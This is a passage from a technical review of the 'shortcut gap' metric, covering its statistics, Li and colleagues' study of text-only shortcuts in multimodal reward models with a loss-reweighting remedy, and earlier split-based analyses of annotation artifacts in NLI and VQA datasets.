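SE = √( s(1 − s)/n₁ + f(1 − f)/n₂ )

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the shortcut-success and shortcut-fail subsets. For the 400 pairs:

SE = √( 0.85 × 0.15/240 + 0.45 × 0.55/160 ) ≈ 0.046

The standard error is 4.6 points, so a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 31 to 49 points. The shortcut-fail subset contributes roughly three quarters of the variance, partly because it is smaller and partly because f is close to 50%, where the sampling variance of accuracy is highest. With 1,000 pairs split in the same proportions, the standard error would be 2.9 points.

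Two of the three test sets that Li and colleagues used have 400 pairs each. A ten-point difference between two models' gaps could easily be chance at that size, because the standard error of the difference would be about 6.4 points if the models were tested on separate sets. Models are usually tested on the same items, though, and Athreya and Malladi point out that comparing the models item by item then gives a tighter interval than checking whether their separate intervals overlap.

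A bootstrap gives an interval without the formula. Klein and colleagues use one for kappa. They draw as many items as the test contains, with replacement, recompute the statistic, repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results. For the gap, each item would be drawn together with its marks from both the probe and the full model. The sizes of the subsets would then vary between resamples, as they would with a new test set.

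They found that even with 400 items, intervals for kappa span about 0.2, and they recommend at least 1,000 items. When they applied the method to a published ranking of 52 models by their similarity to people, no model's interval was separate from its neighbours'. They also advise aiming for accuracies around 75% and no higher than 90%, since kappa becomes unstable when there are few errors to compare.

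The probe is 99.5% accurate on POVID, far outside that range, and the shortcut-fail subset contains only two pairs. Changing the full model's answer on one of those pairs would therefore move the gap by 50 points. Li and colleagues' full model gets every pair right, so the largest possible gap under the ceiling formula is zero.

The standard error formula also gives zero in this case, which is misleading, because the usual exact 95% interval for two right answers out of two includes true accuracies as low as 16% on such pairs. A bootstrap doesn't help much either, since about 13% of the draws would contain neither of the two pairs, leaving f undefined.

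In-distribution splits don't always fail this badly. On RLHF-V, the probe is wrong on 58 of the 400 held-out pairs. Those 58 pairs are enough to estimate f with a standard error of at most 6.6 points, but not to detect small differences between models.

A large number of pairs can also give a false impression of precision. The VLFeedback test set has 1,000 instructions with four responses each, which allow up to six pairs per instruction. These pairs share a picture and a question, and each response appears in three of them. Because a reward model gives each response one score, a model that scores the first response above the second and the second above the third must also score the first above the third.

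The six pairs from an instruction are thus not independent tests. If the model tended to get all the pairs from an instruction right or all of them wrong, 6,000 pairs would contain little more information than 1,000. Treating them as independent could make the standard error of its accuracy too small by a factor of up to about 2.4. Resampling whole instructions in the bootstrap, with all their pairs, corrects this. Several questions about the same photograph need the same treatment.

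Neither the formula nor the bootstrap accounts for chance variation in the probe's training. A probe retrained with a different random order of examples would get somewhat different items right, so some items would move to the other subset. Measuring the effect on the gap requires training several probes and computing the gap for each.

### Figures to report with the gap

Papers that report a gap should also give p, s, f and the sizes of the two subsets. From these, a reader can reconstruct the four counts and calculate the overall accuracy, the ceiling, kappa and the standard error. Papers should also give the number of questions if several pairs come from the same one.

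It is useful to give s and f separately because very different models can have the same gap. With a probe that is right 60% of the time, one model might have s = 0.95 and f = 0.55, and another s = 0.70 and f = 0.30. Both gaps are 40 points. Under the copying model, both copy the probe on 40% of the pairs, but the first is right on 92% of the remaining pairs and the second on only 50%, which is no better than guessing.

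The value of f is also informative by itself. Li and colleagues compare the shortcut-fail subset to the "worst group" in robustness research, where researchers often report a model's accuracy on the group of items it handles worst. In a test with two options, an f clearly below 50% means the full model usually picks the same wrong answer as the probe. If f is 55%, the model picks the correct answer slightly more often than the probe's wrong one, even if the gap is large.

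## The study of multimodal reward models

Li and colleagues named the gap in a study presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They asked why a reward model can rank answers almost perfectly on data like its training set but badly on other data. They argue that the model has learned text patterns that hold only in its training set, and the gap is their main evidence.

### Three datasets and nine tests

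All three datasets consist mostly of questions about pictures and requests to describe them, but they differ in where the questions come from and how their makers decided which answer was better.

| Dataset | Source of questions | Training questions | Test questions | Answers per question | How the better answer was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | SVIT, LLaVA and others | 79,258 | 1,000 | 4 | GPT-4V rated the answers |
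| POVID | LLaVA-Instruct-150k | 16,336 | 400 | 2 | GPT-4V put errors into a correct answer |
| RLHF-V | UniMM-Chat | 5,265 | 400 | 2 | People corrected the errors in a model's answer |

In POVID and RLHF-V, one answer in each pair is an edited version of the other. The editing may leave a trace that a model can recognise without seeing the image.

Li and colleagues trained one InternVL2-8B reward model on each dataset and tested all three models on all three test sets. Training and test sets shared no images. Each model went through its data once, with 128 pairs per update, so the RLHF-V model received only about 41 updates. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

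| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The three in-distribution tests, on the diagonal, average 91.4%. The six transfers to another dataset average 68.1%, which is 23 points lower.

The drop is uneven. The VLFeedback model does slightly better on POVID than on its own test set, but loses 18 points on RLHF-V. The POVID model, which makes no errors on its own test set, gets 47.8% on RLHF-V. That is 191 of 400 pairs, which a model could easily score by guessing, though Li and colleagues describe it as below random.

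The VLFeedback model had far more training data than the other two, but the number of questions explains little of why it transfers best. When the researchers retrained it on a random sample of 3,000 questions, its average accuracy on the other two datasets was 78.8%, against 79.3% with all 79,000. The POVID model averaged 53.9% and the RLHF-V model 71.3%. The experiment is weaker evidence about the number of pairs, because four answers to a question allow up to six pairs, so 3,000 VLFeedback questions can supply up to 18,000 pairs, more than the whole of POVID.

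Li and colleagues think the datasets transfer differently mainly because some contain more text-only patterns than others. But their text-only probe got 85.4% in-distribution on VLFeedback and 85.5% on RLHF-V, so these two datasets are about equally easy to solve from text. VLFeedback's text patterns may be more widely valid, for example because they reflect what a clear and complete answer looks like. In that case, the kind of pattern would affect transfer more than the amount.

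Length is one pattern that reverses between the datasets, since the preferred answer is usually the shorter one in POVID and the longer one in RLHF-V. If the test pairs resemble the training pairs, a model that had learned only to prefer shorter answers from POVID would get about 32% on RLHF-V. The actual POVID-trained model gets 47.8%, which might partly reflect such a preference. A model that had learned only to prefer longer answers from RLHF-V would also get about 32% on POVID. The actual RLHF-V-trained model gets 75%, so length can't be the main thing it learned.

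### The measured gaps

Shortcut-Failure Degradation is measured for one transfer at a time, and the probe that splits the test set is trained on the same dataset as the full model. Across the six transfers, the gap ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. Li and colleagues conclude that text-only shortcuts "heavily" dominate how these models score answers.

That is a strong interpretation even under the assumptions that favour it. If the full model copies the probe on some pairs and judges the rest independently, the gap equals the share of pairs on which it copies. An average gap of 39.5 points would then mean that about 40% of the answers come from the text pattern. In the transfer with the largest gap, the share is a little over half.

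The accuracy on the shortcut-fail subset is more telling. The overall accuracy a equals f + p × gap, where f is the full model's accuracy on the shortcut-fail subset and p is the probe's overall accuracy. So for a transfer with the average accuracy and the average gap:

f = 68.1 − 39.5p

This is below 50% whenever the probe gets more than 46% of the pairs right. With a probe at 60%, for instance, the full model would get 84% of the shortcut-success subset right and 44% of the shortcut-fail subset. (No single transfer need have these values, since they come from averages over six.)

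Difficulty alone doesn't explain an accuracy below 50% on the shortcut-fail subset. If the pairs were just too hard, the full model would guess and get about half of them right. If it does clearly worse, something in the wording or the labels must be leading both models to the same wrong answers.

### Other evidence in the study

For two example transfers, Li and colleagues also plotted the full model's reward scores against the probe's and found that the two were correlated. Scores contain more information than right and wrong answers because they show how strongly a model prefers one answer. But training determines only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so the comparison should use those differences. Some correlation should also be expected between any two models that give low scores to garbled or irrelevant answers.

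In the POVID case study, both models failed after the researchers reworded the two answers. This comes closer to testing reliance than the gap does, because it changes the wording and keeps the picture the same. But the researchers changed both answers at once, so it is hard to say which change caused the failures.

Balancing pairs by length barely lowered the probes' accuracy, but those tests used only in-distribution data. They don't show whether length contributes to the gaps on the transfers, where the direction of the length bias can reverse.

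Another experiment changed how many image tiles the full model could use. InternVL2 divides a picture into tiles and encodes each one, and the main experiments allowed up to six. Li and colleagues suspected that models learn text patterns first because pictures contain a lot of fine detail and are harder to learn from. If so, more tiles should make the picture easier to use and reduce the gap.

The results partly agree. For the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V, using more tiles generally raised transfer accuracy and narrowed the gaps. In-distribution accuracy stayed about the same. Going from six tiles to twelve barely reduced the gaps further, and the researchers call the gain in accuracy insubstantial. The VLFeedback model, which already transferred fairly well, did not follow this trend.

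### Does the gap measure dependence?

Li and colleagues claim that the gap directly measures dependence on text-only shortcuts. They also write that it isolates this failure from other robustness problems that a more general metric might pick up.

That is true only if the full model and the probe have no other reason to fail on the same pairs. The paper reports no controls for other reasons, such as comparing pairs of similar difficulty or checking whether the labels in the shortcut-fail subset are right.

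One reason is specific to this design. The researchers assume that all three datasets reward faithful and helpful answers, but POVID's labels mark only which answer contains planted errors, while GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback reflect a broader judgement of quality. Suppose GPT-4V preferred a rich description with one small mistake to a short and faultless one. A full model trained on POVID would choose the short description because it had detected the mistake. The probe might choose it too, because the short description has less extra detail. Both choices would count as wrong, and the pair would add to the gap even though the full model had used the picture properly.

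The study's three probes would allow a useful check without further training. To examine the POVID model on RLHF-V, one could split RLHF-V's test pairs a second time with the probe trained on VLFeedback. That probe hasn't learned POVID's peculiarities, but it should still fail on pairs with wrong labels and on many that are hard for every model. If the gap were much larger with the POVID probe than with the VLFeedback probe, that would suggest the POVID model and the POVID probe had learned something in common from POVID. If the two gaps were similar, a shortcut specific to POVID would be a poor explanation.

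The comparison with worst-group accuracy also has limits. Li and colleagues illustrate shortcuts with a classifier trained on pictures of cows only on grass and camels only in deserts. It may learn to recognise the background and then fail on a cow in a desert. Researchers who know each test picture's background can sort the pictures into groups, such as cows on grass and cows in deserts. In the comparison, the shortcut-fail subset corresponds to the cows in deserts.

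Testing on pictures of cows in deserts and testing on the shortcut-fail subset are both meant to reveal a failure that average accuracy hides. The pictures are grouped by what they show, regardless of how any model performs on them, while preference pairs are put in the shortcut-fail subset because a trained text-only model got them wrong. That subset will therefore include hard and mislabelled pairs as well as those where a text pattern misleads the model.

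Worst-group accuracy corresponds to f, the accuracy on the shortcut-fail subset, rather than to the gap, which is a difference between two accuracies. If a full model improves only on the shortcut-success subset, the gap grows even though the model does no worse on the shortcut-fail subset.

### Reweighting the training pairs

Li and colleagues then used the probe to change how the full model is trained. They argue that removing shortcuts from a dataset by hand is impractical, because people may not notice them. Their method leaves the data unchanged and gives more weight to pairs that can't be judged from the text alone.

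1. Make two copies of the same starting model. The main branch gets the images and the text-only branch doesn't.
2. Train both at the same time on the same preference pairs.
3. For each pair, calculate the Bradley-Terry loss of each branch: L for the main branch and Lₜ for the text-only branch.
4. Calculate the Shortcut-Failure Coefficient, SFC = Lₜ / (L + Lₜ).
5. Multiply the main branch's loss on that pair by the coefficient, and update the main branch with the result.
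6. After training, discard the text-only branch.

The coefficient acts as a constant during each update, so the main branch can't reduce its loss by changing the weights. The finished model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model, but training takes more because there are two models to train.

Some invented cases show what the coefficient does. Suppose a correct branch scores the preferred answer 3 points higher than the rejected answer, for a loss of 0.05, and an incorrect branch scores it 1 point lower, for a loss of 1.31.

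| Text-only branch | Main branch | Lₜ | L | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| wrong | right | 1.31 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| wrong | wrong | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| right | wrong | 0.05 | 1.31 | 0.04 |

The method differs most from ordinary training in the last row, where the main branch gets a pair wrong that could be judged correctly from the text alone. Normally the large loss would push the branch hard towards the right answer, which it could easily reach by learning the text pattern. The coefficient of 0.04 almost eliminates that push.

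The third row also shows that the coefficient depends on how the two losses compare, although Li and colleagues describe a high coefficient as a sign that the text-only branch is struggling. A pair that is equally hard for both branches gets 0.5, the same as a pair that is equally easy for both. Shared difficulty therefore distorts the coefficient less than the gap, which counts every shared failure as evidence of a shortcut.

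The protection is incomplete. The main branch's loss on the pair in the third row is still large, so after weighting, this pair has more influence on the model's training than any of the other three. If its label is wrong, the model learns from that error.

### The approximation 1/(2 − r)

An information-theoretic argument in the appendix connects the coefficient to how much the image matters. It again treats each branch's loss as the uncertainty that remains about the label. With Y for the label, T for the text and V for the image:

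Lₜ ≈ H(Y|T)

L ≈ H(Y|T,V)

Let r be the share of the remaining uncertainty that the image removes:

r = ( H(Y|T) − H(Y|T,V) ) / H(Y|T)

Rearranging gives H(Y|T,V) = (1 − r) H(Y|T). Putting both losses into the coefficient gives:

SFC ≈ H(Y|T) / ( H(Y|T) + (1 − r) H(Y|T) )

H(Y|T) cancels, which leaves:

SFC ≈ 1 / (2 − r)

If the image adds nothing, r is 0 and the coefficient is 0.5. If the image removes half of the remaining uncertainty, the coefficient is about 0.67, and if it removes all of it, the coefficient is 1. Pairs that need the image more get more weight, but at most twice the weight of pairs that don't need it.

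The actual coefficients can vary much more, as the 0.04 in the table shows. The entropies are averages over many cases, but the method uses the losses on a single pair, where the image can make the model's answer worse and give a coefficient below 0.5. The losses also approach the entropies gradually, and the RLHF-V model has only about 41 updates. At the start, when a new scoring layer can't yet tell good answers from bad, both losses should be near 0.69 and all the coefficients near 0.5. Training therefore begins much like ordinary training, and the weights spread out as the two branches diverge.

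Li and colleagues also relate the method to distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on whichever group it handles worst. That approach usually needs a group label for every training example. Their method uses the coefficient instead, on the hypothesis that the model does worst on pairs that can't be decided from the text alone.

### Results with the new weights

With reweighting, average accuracy on the six transfers rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while in-distribution accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. One would expect a small drop like this if the model had partly stopped relying on patterns that were useful on its own dataset.

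Smaller versions of InternVL2 also improved. Average transfer accuracy rose by 6.4 points for the model with 2 billion parameters, 6.8 points for the one with 4 billion, and 10.4 points for the one with 8 billion. Increasing model size alone did not solve the problem, since standard models of all three sizes did poorly on the transfer from POVID to RLHF-V.

The researchers then tested the reward models on selecting answers, a task they are built for. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each benchmark question, the reward model picked the one it scored highest, and GPT-4o graded that answer. MM-Vet covers a range of visual skills, LLaVA-Bench tests helpfulness on varied requests, and MMHal-V tests whether answers are faithful to the picture. Higher scores are better on all three.

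| Reward model | Training method | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | – | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback | reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID | standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID | reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V | reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

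The reweighted model made better choices in all nine comparisons. Some of the differences are small, such as 3.70 against 3.74 on MMHal-V, and may be chance. Others matter in practice. Compared with no selection, choosing answers with the standard RLHF-V model lowered the MM-Vet score by 3.5 points, while the reweighted model raised it by 1.1. The standard POVID model similarly lowered the LLaVA-Bench score, and the reweighted one raised it slightly.

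Li and colleagues also report that the reweighted models were better at handling larger numbers of candidate answers. With more candidates, a poor answer is more likely to win because of a flaw in the reward model.

These results are better evidence than the original gaps that text patterns were harming the models, because the researchers changed how much the models learned from pairs that can be judged from the text alone, and accuracy on new data went up. However, they don't compare their weights with any other weighting scheme, such as one based only on how difficult each pair is for the main branch, so the benefit might come from giving less weight to some of the easy pairs rather than from using the text-only branch. They also don't report how accurate the reweighted models are without images. If these models had come to depend more on images, removing the images should lower their accuracy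 more than it lowered that of the standard models.

### Smaller gaps and higher accuracy

The gap shrank on all six transfers, and Li and colleagues take this to mean that the reweighted models rely less on text. But accuracy also rose, and higher accuracy can shrink the gap by itself.

The size of this effect depends on which pairs the model improves on. The table's first row uses the standard models' average accuracy and average gap, and assumes a probe that is right on 60% of pairs. Each of the other rows raises overall accuracy to 78.5% in a different way. All figures except the starting accuracy, the starting gap and the final accuracy are illustrative.

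| Case | Shortcut-success subset | Shortcut-fail subset | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 83.9% | 44.4% | 39.5 points |
| Same number of points added to both | 94.3% | 54.8% | 39.5 points |
| Same proportion of errors removed from both | 89.1% | 62.5% | 26.6 points |
| All of the improvement in the shortcut-fail subset | 83.9% | 70.4% | 13.5 points |

The third row gives a baseline for a general improvement. Errors fall from 31.9% of pairs to 21.5%, or by about a third. If errors fall by a third in each subset, the gap also shrinks by a third, whatever the probe's accuracy. We would therefore expect a model that had become better at everything to have an average gap of about 27 points, a fall of 13 points with no change in the kind of pairs it gets wrong.

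Only a fall much larger than this suggests that the improvement was concentrated where the text misleads. The same check works for each transfer separately, by multiplying the old gap by the new error rate and dividing by the old error rate. If the new gap is close to the result, the smaller gap adds no information beyond the higher accuracy.

Accuracy on the shortcut-fail subset avoids part of this problem, since it can't improve just because the other subset got worse. But it rises in every row of the table, including the one where the gap doesn't change. The rows differ in how much it rises compared with accuracy on the shortcut-success subset. A rise from 44% to 70% with no change in the other subset would be hard to explain as general improvement. Even then, the model might have replaced the text pattern it relied on with another that works better on the new data.

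The same caution applies to the experiment with more tiles, where gaps fell as accuracy rose.

### Later work on shortcuts in reward models

Researchers have since studied the problem with other measures and remedies. The term "shortcut gap" also has a second meaning. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), which tests 14 models that handle text, images and sound, uses it for a model's accuracy on the text alone minus the 25% expected from guessing among four options. That gap ranged from 9 to 23 points and averaged 16. With all the inputs, the models scored roughly 45 to 55 points above guessing, so the paper concludes that text-only shortcuts account for a minority of their performance. This measure does not split the test set or use a second model. A high value means that a model can get answers from the text, not that it fails where a text-only probe fails.

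*DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lists bias from textual style as one of three main weaknesses of existing preference data for multimodal reward models.

The rejected answers are a likely source of such bias, and one remedy is to construct them more carefully. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), Li, Fan and colleagues, a different team from the one that named the gap, trained a small scoring layer on top of a frozen model. They made each rejected answer by altering a correct caption, for example by changing a red fence to a blue one. The two captions then have the same author, style and length, and differ in one fact about the picture. When the team instead used another picture's caption as the rejected answer, the scoring layer reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on a benchmark than the model had without any training. They attribute this to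 a shortcut based on length and style.

This supports the account of POVID, where near-perfect accuracy in training also came with poor results elsewhere. It also shows that a model can fail this way without ignoring the image altogether. A caption from another picture usually doesn't match the image, so a model could reject it by checking only the image's general topic. Even careful edits left some trace, since the altered caption was around 5% shorter in about a third of the pairs, and the trained scoring layers still responded to length.

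*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also reweights training pairs but uses a different probe. Its reward models judge only text, so there is no image to remove. During training, the method changes surface features of the preferred answer, such as formatting or wordiness, measures how much the model's preference shifts, and gives less weight to pairs with large shifts. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, this raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

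The two methods can treat the same pair differently. A text-only branch lowers the weight of a pair that can be judged from the text alone, even if the main branch is judging it from the picture. DynaCF lowers the weight only if the model being trained reacts to the surface change, and that reaction varies during training. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights once, before training, the smaller model's overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 66.4%, compared with 69.0% without reweighting. It reached 73.1% when they recalculated the weights throughout training.

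## The same split in language inference and visual question answering

Seven years before the reward-model study, researchers were already dividing test sets by what a restricted model could solve. Others have since divided them by lists of word patterns, by rules that combine words and objects, by how rare an answer is, and by what the tested models can answer without the image. The same model can have a large gap in scores between the parts under one division and a much smaller gap under another. Most of the scores below come from outdated models, so they are useful for seeing how the gaps vary, not for measuring current ability.

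### A classifier that counts words

Gururangan and colleagues studied SNLI and MultiNLI, two datasets for language inference. Each item is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, neutral if it might be true, and contradiction if it can't be.

Crowd workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and they fell into habits. They could contradict a caption about people doing something by writing that the people were sleeping. For a neutral sentence, they could add a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment in SNLI.

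The probe was fastText, a simple classifier based on the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text. Given only the hypothesis, it classified 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly and 53.9% of MultiNLI's. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

The researchers then tested three full models that saw both sentences. MultiNLI has two test sets, one with the same genres of text as the training data and one with new genres. All figures are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points.

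| Test set | Full model | Overall | Shortcut-success subset | Shortcut-fail subset | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 23.0 |
| SNLI | ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 21.3 |
| SNLI | DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 20.7 |
| MultiNLI, same genres | DAM | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 | 29.5 |
| MultiNLI, same genres | ESIM | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 | 26.9 |
| MultiNLI, same genres | DIIN | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 | 23.5 |
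| MultiNLI, new genres | DAM | 72.1 | 85.7 | 56.2 | 29.5 |
| MultiNLI, new genres | ESIM | 73.1 | 85.2 | 58.9 | 26.3 |
| MultiNLI, new genres | DIIN | 76.5 | 86.8 | 64.4 | 22.4 |

Gururangan and colleagues correctly write that the models owe most of their success to the items the probe also gets right, but those items also make up most of the test set. On SNLI, they account for 72% of DIIN's correct answers and 67% of the test items.

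The gaps are better evidence, though they suggest less reliance than the paper's phrase "rely heavily" does. A model that only repeated the probe's answers would get nothing right on the shortcut-fail subset, and guessing among three labels would get 33% right. These models got 56–73% right. Under the copying model, which works the same way with three labels, the SNLI gaps imply that the full models copy the probe on a little over a fifth of the items and get 90–92% of the rest right.

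### What remains after the easy items are gone

The shortcut-fail subset may still contain clues. Gururangan and colleagues released theirs as an additional benchmark but warned that such items "might not necessarily be artifact-free".

Their example is the word "no", a strong sign of contradiction. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining items with "no" are mostly neutral or entailments. The word is still a clue, but now it points to different labels. A model trained on data filtered this way could learn the new clue and do well on a test set filtered the same way.

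The easy items can also involve real inference. The step from "dog" to "animal" is valid, even though "animal" also gives the label away. The problem is how often each kind of wording goes with each label, so no single item is faulty. The researchers therefore thought it might be better to balance the clues across labels than to delete the items that contain them.

### New genres, but the same clues

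The MultiNLI test set with new genres is an early case of this split on out-of-distribution data. The gaps barely changed, and the probe's accuracy fell only from 53.9% to 52.3%, so the clues were nearly as useful in the new genres. This is unsurprising, because crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both test sets under the same instructions, and a shortcut that comes from how people wrote the answers still works when the text comes from a new source.

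Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, tried sources that differ more. They trained hypothesis-only models on SNLI and on MultiNLI and tested them on other datasets, including JOCI, in which people judged automatically paired sentences. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random item with a given label above a random item without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

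| Hypothesis-only model trained on | SNLI | MultiNLI, same genres | SICK | JOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| MultiNLI | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

SICK's sentences were also paired automatically, but the clues still worked there to some extent. On JOCI, the clues from SNLI were useless, and those from MultiNLI were slightly misleading.

The team then trained DIIN with more weight on examples whose labels are hard to guess from the hypothesis. Each weight was roughly one divided by the probability that a hypothesis-only model gave to the correct label. For the model trained on MultiNLI, one setting cut the accuracy gap between the two subsets from 18.7 points to 8.4. But the method looks like a failure on these figures alone, because accuracy fell on both subsets, from 84.9% to 70.6% on the items the probe gets right and from 66.2% to 62.2% on the others.

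Its accuracy on JOCI still rose from 41.2% to 48.6%. MultiNLI's clues are misleading on JOCI, so the model had probably come to rely on them less. In this case, the smaller gap was a better guide to behaviour on new data than accuracy on the shortcut-fail subset.

### Splitting by word patterns

A trained probe doesn't show which clue it used on a given item. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) replaced the probe with an explicit list of patterns from the training hypotheses. Each pattern has up to three words, which may have other words between them, and occurs in at least 50 training examples. For SNLI, they kept patterns that go with one label more than 80% of the time. For example, a hypothesis that starts with "A" and ends three words later with "outdoors" is an entailment in 95.9% of cases.

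An item is easy if all the patterns in its hypothesis point to the correct label, and hard if they all point to wrong ones. The researchers left out items with conflicting patterns. The SNLI test set probably has 1,760 easy items and 327 hard ones, together about a fifth of the set. The paper gives these two counts the other way around, but patterns that are right more than 80% of the time should produce far more easy items than hard ones.

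Here are the results for four models trained on SNLI. The last column gives their accuracy on the shortcut-fail subset that Gururangan and colleagues made with fastText.

| Full model | Overall | Easy by patterns | Hard by patterns | Gap by patterns | Hard for fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.5 | 97.2 | 58.9 | 38.3 | 69.3 |
| ESIM | 87.6 | 97.7 | 68.2 | 29.5 | 75.2 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 98.2 | 71.2 | 27.0 | 80.3 |
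| RoBERTa | 91.7 | 98.9 | 75.8 | 23.1 | 82.7 |

RoBERTa's gap is 23.1 points under the pattern split but only about 13 under the fastText split. The table doesn't list RoBERTa's accuracy on the items fastText gets right, so the second gap uses a figure of about 96%, calculated from the overall accuracy and the subset sizes. InferSent's gap is 38.3 points under the pattern split and about 23 under the fastText split. The pattern split gives larger gaps because it keeps only the items with the strongest clues.

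Both of RoBERTa's gaps are smaller than InferSent's, but RoBERTa also makes only 54% as many errors. A general improvement that removed the same proportion of errors from both subsets would have shrunk InferSent's gap under the fastText split to about 12 points. So RoBERTa's smaller gap isn't evidence that it relies less on the clues.

### The assumption that an unbiased model scores alike on both parts

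Liu and colleagues say explicitly that an ideally unbiased model should have about the same accuracy on the easy and hard subsets, which most uses of the split assume without stating. This assumption requires the subsets to be equally difficult for a model that ignores the patterns, and the labels in both to be equally reliable.

The paper's example of a hard item casts doubt on this. Its premise has "a bare-chested man" putting his head and arm into a toilet seat ring, and its hypothesis has "a gentleman with no chest hair" wrangling his way through a toilet seat. The official label is entailment, but "bare-chested" normally means shirtless, and a shirtless man may have chest hair. A careful reader could well answer "neutral", and a model that did the same would be marked wrong on the hard subset.

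Another experiment in the study allows a rough test of the assumption. The researchers removed every training example that contained a pattern, retrained the models, and compared them with models trained on random samples of the same size. With the strictest filter, which removed all patterns that go with one label more than half the time, only 4% of SNLI's training data was left. InferSent's results were:

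| Training data | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 4% | 93.8% | 48.7% | 45.1 points |
| The 4% without patterns | 64.6% | 56.0% | 8.6 points |

The 7.3-point rise on the hard items is good evidence that the patterns had been misleading the model, because nothing else about the filtered data should have made those items easier. The fall on the easy items is harder to interpret, because a model that never sees "nobody" in training loses both a clue and the chance to learn how to handle the word.

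The gap remaining after the filter was 8.6 points for InferSent, 14.5 for DAM and 7.7 for ESIM on SNLI, and between 11.6 and 22.4 points on MultiNLI. It could come from rarer clues that the filter missed or from a real difference in difficulty. Until someone separates these two causes, a gap of zero is a doubtful baseline for an unbiased model.

### Rules that combine words and objects

In visual question answering, some shortcuts use the picture. If a question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket, the answer is nearly always "tennis". The rule fails when the question is "What sport is the field in the background for?" and the photograph shows a racket in front of a soccer field.

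*Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) searched for such rules in VQA v2, a large dataset of questions about photographs. The researchers used an object detector to list what was in each picture. They then reduced every training example to an unordered set of question words, detected objects and the answer, and used a standard algorithm to find combinations that occur often. A combination became a rule if it occurred about eight times or more and predicted its answer correctly at least 30% of the time. The researchers kept only the more reliable of two rules with the same conditions but different answers, and dropped a longer rule if a shorter one gave the same answer more reliably.

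They found about 1.12 million rules. Roughly 50,000 use only words, 77,000 use only objects, and the remaining 90% or so combine the two.

They used the rules to divide the validation set:

- Counterexamples: 63,298 items for which every matching rule gives a wrong answer.
- Easy: 147,681 items for which at least one matching rule gives the right answer.
- Left out: 3,375 items that no rule matches.

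UpDown, a widely used model at the time, scored 76.69% on the easy items and 33.91% on the counterexamples, a gap of nearly 43 points. ViLBERT, a stronger model with additional pretraining, scored 80.50% and 39.24%. Dancette and colleagues conclude that the models exploit the rules.

The two groups differ in other ways, however. Most yes/no questions are in the easy group, while questions beginning with "what", "where" or "why" are mostly counterexamples. Naming an object or giving a reason is harder than choosing between two answers, so even a model that used no shortcut would probably score lower on the counterexamples. Some counterexamples come from mistakes by the object detector, such as labelling a scooter as a skateboard.

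The easy group is also loosely defined, because one correct rule is enough to put an item there, even if several others are wrong. When the researchers combined the rules into one classifier by weighted vote, it scored only 61% on the easy items. On many of the easy items it got wrong, most of the weight must have gone to a wrong answer.

### Shortcuts a text-only probe would miss

One rule predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and there is a skateboard in the picture. It matches 31 validation items and is right on 27 of them. UpDown and ViLBERT answered "skateboarding" on all 31, including the four where that was wrong. A question-only model never answered "skateboarding" on these items and mostly answered "baseball".

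If that question-only model were the probe, the 27 items would go into the shortcut-fail subset. The full models answer these items correctly, so their use of the skateboard rule would narrow the gap. A text-only probe can therefore miss a shortcut that involves the picture, and such a shortcut can even make a model look less dependent on shortcuts.

The example is only suggestive. Dancette and colleagues picked it from a very long list because the models' answers matched it closely, and only four of the items distinguish a model that follows the rule from one that recognises the sport.

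### Debiasing methods on a different split

By 2021, researchers had developed many methods to stop models from relying on shortcuts. They usually tested them on VQA-CP, which Agrawal, Batra and colleagues had regrouped so that the common answers differed between training and test. Dancette and colleagues applied seven of these methods to UpDown and trained the resulting models on the ordinary data. The table shows five of the seven methods. The VQA-CP scores come from models trained on the regrouped data.

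| Method | VQA-CP | Counterexamples | Easy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown alone | 39.74 | 33.91 | 76.69 | 42.8 |
| RUBi | 44.23 | 32.25 | 75.03 | 42.8 |
| LMH | 52.05 | 34.26 | 73.12 | 38.9 |
| LMH+CSS | 58.95 | 34.36 | 62.08 | 27.7 |
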